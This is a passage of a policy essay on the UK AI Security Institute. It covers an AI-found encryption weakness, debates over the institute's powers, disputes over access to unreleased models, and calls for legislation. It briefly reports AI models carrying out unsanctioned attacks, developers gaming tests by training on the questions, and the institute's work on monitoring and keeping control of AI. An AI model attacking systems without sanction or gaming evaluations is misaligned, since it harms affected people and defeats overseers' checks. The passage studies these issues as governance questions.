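Days later, Britain learned of an AI advance that the institute may have had no part in finding. On 2 December 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He said the centre had heard of it from its American partner through classified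 channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company had found the weaknesses "in recent months", while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The companies said they would not publish exact dates. According to Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, which summarises reporting by Axios, talks with America's National Security Agency and the institute's American counterpart began in the summer. The companies told officials that progress had been far faster than they themselves had expected.

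It is not clear whether the institute knew about the weaknesses. The joint statement mentions only the US government, and Martin's report does not mention the institute. The institute may not have known, because the weaknesses were found in models that the companies had not released. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. But the institute works closely with its American counterpart and has had the head of GCHQ on its advisory board, so it could have heard from either.

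If the institute did not know, it missed one of the most important advances of the year. Britain still learned of it from the Americans, and a warning from an ally serves the 2023 mission of sparing the country surprise as well as one from the institute, provided it comes in time. Whitehouse did not say when the Americans had passed the warning on. The government had months to prepare if it came in the summer, but almost no time if it came in the week of the announcement.

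Britain was fairly well prepared in either case. About 70% of its internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, which rests on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. The NCSC left its timetable unchanged, with the most important systems due to switch by the end of 2030. Engineers had begun the work because quantum computers may one day break today's encryption, and it turned out to protect against AI as well. The preparation was useful without anyone having to predict the AI discovery, which is a strong argument for preparedness over forecasting. It was still unfinished, however, with about 30% of traffic yet to switch.

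Secrecy makes the institute's overall record hard to judge. Ilott and Leung wrote that it could not publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. If its staff found a dangerous ability, told the company and a minister, and the company fixed the problem before release, the public might never hear of it. The known cases may therefore underrepresent its successes, but secrecy can also hide failures, such as a late warning or one a minister ignored. Because Burnham published the November letter, outsiders know what the institute told a Prime Minister and when, but they still cannot tell whether it had said the same thing privately in the summer.

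## How supporters and critics judged what the institute was for

Hardly anyone seems to have based an argument about the institute on the phrase "minimise surprise". People who quote the mission mostly do so to explain what the institute is. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is typical. It quotes the mission once, to describe the institute's mandate, and its later argument for regulating AI developers does not depend on the quotation.

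Two politicians have expressed a similar idea. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release on the institute's first trends report, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was helping government to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

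That is roughly the early-warning standard. Few critics object to it, but critics do complain that warning is not enough. In August 2026 Ritchie wrote in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that anyone who thinks the institute makes regulation unnecessary "misreads what AISI is for", since its role is only to advise.

### The case for an evaluator without powers

The supporters' argument has four steps, and the first three are close to the reasons in the founding paper:

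1. A government cannot govern a technology it does not understand.
2. Outsiders cannot check the tests that companies run on their own models.
3. Some tests need secret knowledge that only a state has.
4. So a state should have its own testers, even if they have no power over the companies.

Prime ministers of both main parties have argued that the government should understand AI before legislating on it. In a speech shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sunak doubted that ministers could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand. In January 2025, Keir Starmer, the Labour Prime Minister, promised to "test AI long before we regulate". Ritchie and colleagues record both remarks. The argument is a good reason to start testing, but it sets no standard for when a government knows enough to legislate, so ministers can use it to put off a law indefinitely. While in opposition,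 Kyle attacked Sunak for doing this, but Labour later delayed its own bill.

Sunak also said that the public should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a similar reason for state testing: government researchers avoid the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for the institute and became its chief scientist, goes further in *Reflections on AISI*. Irving once believed that most of the worthwhile technical safety research belonged inside AI companies, but now calls that "a bad take" because company teams tend to work within a narrow range of strategies, partly out of groupthink.

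Private evaluators can also check companies, but they may not be free to publish what they see. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, told Burnham on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A state evaluator can at least tell ministers what it leaves out of its public reports.

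The point about secret knowledge is the least disputed. Testing whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent may require someone who knows the classified parts of the process, but a university could test a recruitment tool for bias without classified information. Taken alone, the point supports a narrower institute than the one ministers founded, something like the security-focused institute that Kyle announced in 2025.

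The last step is the most contested. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* defends it most directly, arguing that the AI Safety Institute should be an independent technical body and that making it a regulator would threaten the trust it depends on. A company may be more willing to share an unreleased model with a scientific partner than with an inspector who can punish it.

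Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that the institute "moves as quickly as a tech startup" and begins large-scale tests as soon as it gets a model. The institute tests Anthropic's models, so his praise is better evidence that companies like the arrangement than that the testing is strict. Irving gives examples of the testers' influence inside government. One is that, within days of arriving, Irving was helping with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety pledges that AI companies made in May 2024.

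*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute "highly effective" and counts similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. It credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and with bringing skilled people into government for less than they could earn elsewhere. This is a strong case for having the institute, but it does not show that the institute is all Britain needs.

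### Finding a danger and stopping it

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how data and AI affect society, questioned the powers of the government's institute six months after it opened. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) compared the arrangement to testing new drugs by the drug companies' own standards, with a regulator that cannot refuse approval. It called evaluations "meaningless" unless somebody could block a dangerous release.

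"Meaningless" is too strong, because a company has its own reasons to fix a weakness that criminals could exploit, and Narayan says that the institute and the developers find and fix such weaknesses before systems are in wide use. The objection is much stronger where a company disagrees about the danger, or where a fix would delay a valuable product. Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

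The Ada researchers also thought that today's tests could not establish whether a model was safe, so it is less clear how testers would decide what to block. Drug regulators avoid this difficulty by keeping a drug off the market unless the company's trials show that it is safe and effective. The same rule for AI would block every model that can't be shown to be safe, which at present might include all of the most capable ones. A workable rule would probably have to be less strict, such as blocking a model only when there is evidence of a specific, serious danger that the developer has not dealt with.

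Britain's size is another difficulty. Ritchie and colleagues warn that companies may leave the British market rather than meet requirements nobody else imposes, so they propose basing British rules on pledges developers have already made and on what the European Union requires. The Ada researchers were more confident that companies would want to keep a market of nearly 70 million people. Even if companies stayed, a British ban would give only partial protection, because a hacker abroad could use the banned model against a British hospital.

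### Who decides what the institute sees

Trust is supposed to secure access to models, but access has been unreliable from the start. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the AI Safety Institute the early access it had requested to their latest models. When testers did get access, they could usually only send prompts to a model and read its answers. They could not inspect the training data, which might have helped them work out what dangerous abilities to look for.

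By 2026 ministers were treating early access to AI models as one of the institute's main achievements. In a Lords exchange on 16 June, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. Another peer replied that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to anyone without American citizenship. In August Narayan called Britain's early access "really, really unique", according to IT Pro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

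A month later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Kelly points out that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The earlier model was apparently Mythos 5.1.

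The Americans soon reversed their decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could share models with Britain again, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. In that time, a company could have released a finished model without the institute seeing it.

A law could stop a company from refusing access for its own convenience. It would be less effective against White House opposition, because an American company given contradictory orders by London and Washington would probably obey Washington. Statutory access would therefore address the problem of 2024 better than that of September 2026, which needs an agreement between the two governments.

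A smaller reform, a duty to report refusals, would help in both cases. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines to provide a model. Reporting refusals would not give testers access, but it would give hospitals and banks some early warning that a powerful model the institute had not examined was coming.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest relying less on early access. They want the institute to help build Britain's industry of AI assurance firms, which check AI systems for others, and to research neglected problems such as how to trace what AI agents do. Inspect, the institute's free testing software, is already useful for the first job, and several other countries' institutes use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that their plan would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit, and they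 warn against overstretching its technical staff. The plan could make the institute more secure, but assurance firms mostly check systems that customers already have or are about to use. If the institute did less testing before release, it would do less of the work that best served its 2023 mission.

### Harms that testers miss

A thorough test can still miss harm that arises when people use a system. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to dozens of people who work on evaluations and found that developers could game the tests by training a model on the questions, and that a small change to a product could undo its safety features. The version that testers see may therefore not be the one the public gets. Most fundamentally, the researchers argued that a system's safety depends on where and how people use it. A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a drug and at what dose,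 but the maker of a general-purpose model cannot know all its uses.

The institute has never certified systems as safe, so the argument about use counts less against it than it would against a licensing body. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model can break into a network, but someone would have to study a benefits office to learn whether it can rely on a chatbot. The problem of changing versions is more serious for early warning, because ministers could receive an accurate report on a model that nobody outside the company ever uses.

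The Ada researchers proposed that the institute work with the regulators of particular sectors and study products in use, starting with AI tools that the government was piloting. Ministers have continued to have existing regulators deal with how people use AI while the institute studies the most advanced models. This division is sensible if those regulators have the skills, but the Ada researchers thought the regulators needed more resources and better ways of testing.

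Critics also worry that focusing on future advances draws effort away from present harms. The UK government conceded in the founding paper that some AI risks "already manifest as harms to people today", while the existence of others was more contentious. The Ada researchers gave the example of voice cloning, which fraudsters were already using widely in 2024. Since voice cloning could no longer surprise anyone in government, the institute could have fully carried out its 2023 mission without doing anything about it.

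Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which covers discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain. If the government created one, the institute could concentrate on advanced models while the new body dealt with everyday harms.

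Irving answers the complaint by saying that oversight has to cover both risks that are already here and those that may never arrive, as well as those in between, and that each needs different work. When a danger is familiar and companies have defences against it, as with jailbreaks, the institute can attack those defences. When its staff began work on keeping control of AI systems, no developer had any defences, so the staff had to simulate some to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring as one such defence. Research on a speculative danger was useful preparation in this case, although Irving does not claim that the institute caused the companies to act.

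In a January 2026 debate, a member of the House of Lords raised a different worry, that the institute was working out what AI does but not what it should do (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). The peer recalled that in 1982 the government had asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the ethics of human embryology before many of the techniques existed. The criticism fairly describes a gap in British policy, but a technical institute is a poor place to fill it. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in November, decisions about which risks society should accept belong to a government that answers to Parliament.

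### Independence and the new name

The AI Safety Institute needs companies' goodwill, so it may hesitate to offend them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the companies as holding all the power, since they can stop cooperating at any time and the institute has no recourse. Many of the evaluators who spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute thought that current testing methods suited companies better than regulators or the public. The AI Safety Institute has also recruited heavily from the leading laboratories, so its staff may share their former colleagues' assumptions.

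The institute would struggle to find people who can test these models but have never worked with their developers, and former insiders know where to look for problems. Its published work is some evidence against capture by the companies. In autumn 2026 it reported unsanctioned attacks by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, findings that were probably unwelcome to both companies. But outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever softened or withheld a finding to protect its access. The Tony Blair Institute's plan for an arm's-length body would make the institute more independent of ministers, but it would still need the companies' cooperation.

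When Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, the larger concern was ministers' influence. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, saw the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected that the models have security weaknesses of their own, so using them for defence can make a country less safe.

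The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* that people speak of safety when something, such as an aircraft, might be faulty, and of security when they fear an attack. The group thought the change from "safety" to "security" showed that governments increasingly saw AI as a source of national power. It also thought "safety" had become politically awkward because some people now took it to include emotional harm. Ritchie and colleagues suggested that Britain may have wanted its language to match that of its American ally after Trump's election, but they judged that the institute's fundamental objectives had not changed.

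They were largely right about the dangerous abilities of advanced models, but not about bias and freedom of speech. Dropping those subjects kept the institute out of an American political dispute. It also meant that a state body stopped evaluating AI's effects on minority groups, an area where the Ada Lovelace Institute had already found testing weak. The fear that security would crowd out every other kind of safety has not come true. The institute's most prominent warning of 2026 was about humans losing control of AI, a concern about faulty systems at least as much as about attackers.

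### The debate over statutory powers

Labour won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models. In early 2025 the government told MPs that it would soon consult on those rules and put the institute on a statutory footing. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers. A statutory footing means that a law establishes the institute, which makes it harder for ministers to abolish or redirect it. The law need not give the institute any power over companies.

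Campaigners have used similar language to argue for much bigger changes. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, wants to make the institute a regulator, and says the government has already promised to move it from an advisory to a statutory role. But the government promised to support voluntary cooperation, which is less than a promise to regulate. The main proposals for the institute differ most on whether it should have power over the release of AI models.

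| Proposal from | What the institute would become | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | A tester with a legal right to see models and their training data | Could block them, as could other regulators |
| Tony Blair Institute | An independent technical body | None |
| ControlAI | An independent regulator of frontier AI | Could enforce safety standards |

Ministers soon became less definite. When an MP asked Kyle in July 2025 whether he would give the institute statutory powers, a junior minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the Lords a similar answer in October. Neither answer settled the question of statutory powers, because the institute is mainly concerned with the few systems not covered by "most". Asked about compulsory safety assessments in April 2026, Narayan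 said the institute's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Pressure for a law grew after the summer's incidents with AI agents. In August Narayan told Reuters that the government would look at compulsory testing before release if regulation seemed likely to help. At an event in Parliament on 7 September, speakers called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for the institute, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". News of the White House's request broke the next day. By late October Taylor (2026) was asking whether the institute was still fit for purpose, in *The UK's AI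 Security Institute*, an article in Parliament's magazine The House.

On 18 November, Byrne's committee published the most detailed case for legislation. It called the institute's work "invaluable" and listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no legal right to see models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt a release. The committee also wanted compulsory incident reports and better protection for whistleblowers, which would give the government information it cannot get from laboratory tests. Most of the gaps concern things the institute was never set up to do, so the committee's praise for it is consistent with the call for new powers.

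Twelve days later Burnham called the institute "a global asset" and credited Sunak with founding it. He set out four principles for AI: human control, openness about risks, independent verification, and use for good. He said the verifiers might work inside the AI companies. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept this, and Burnham replied that some people in the industry had said intervention was needed. He did not say whether the institute would do the verifying, or what would happen if a company refused to let the verifiers in.
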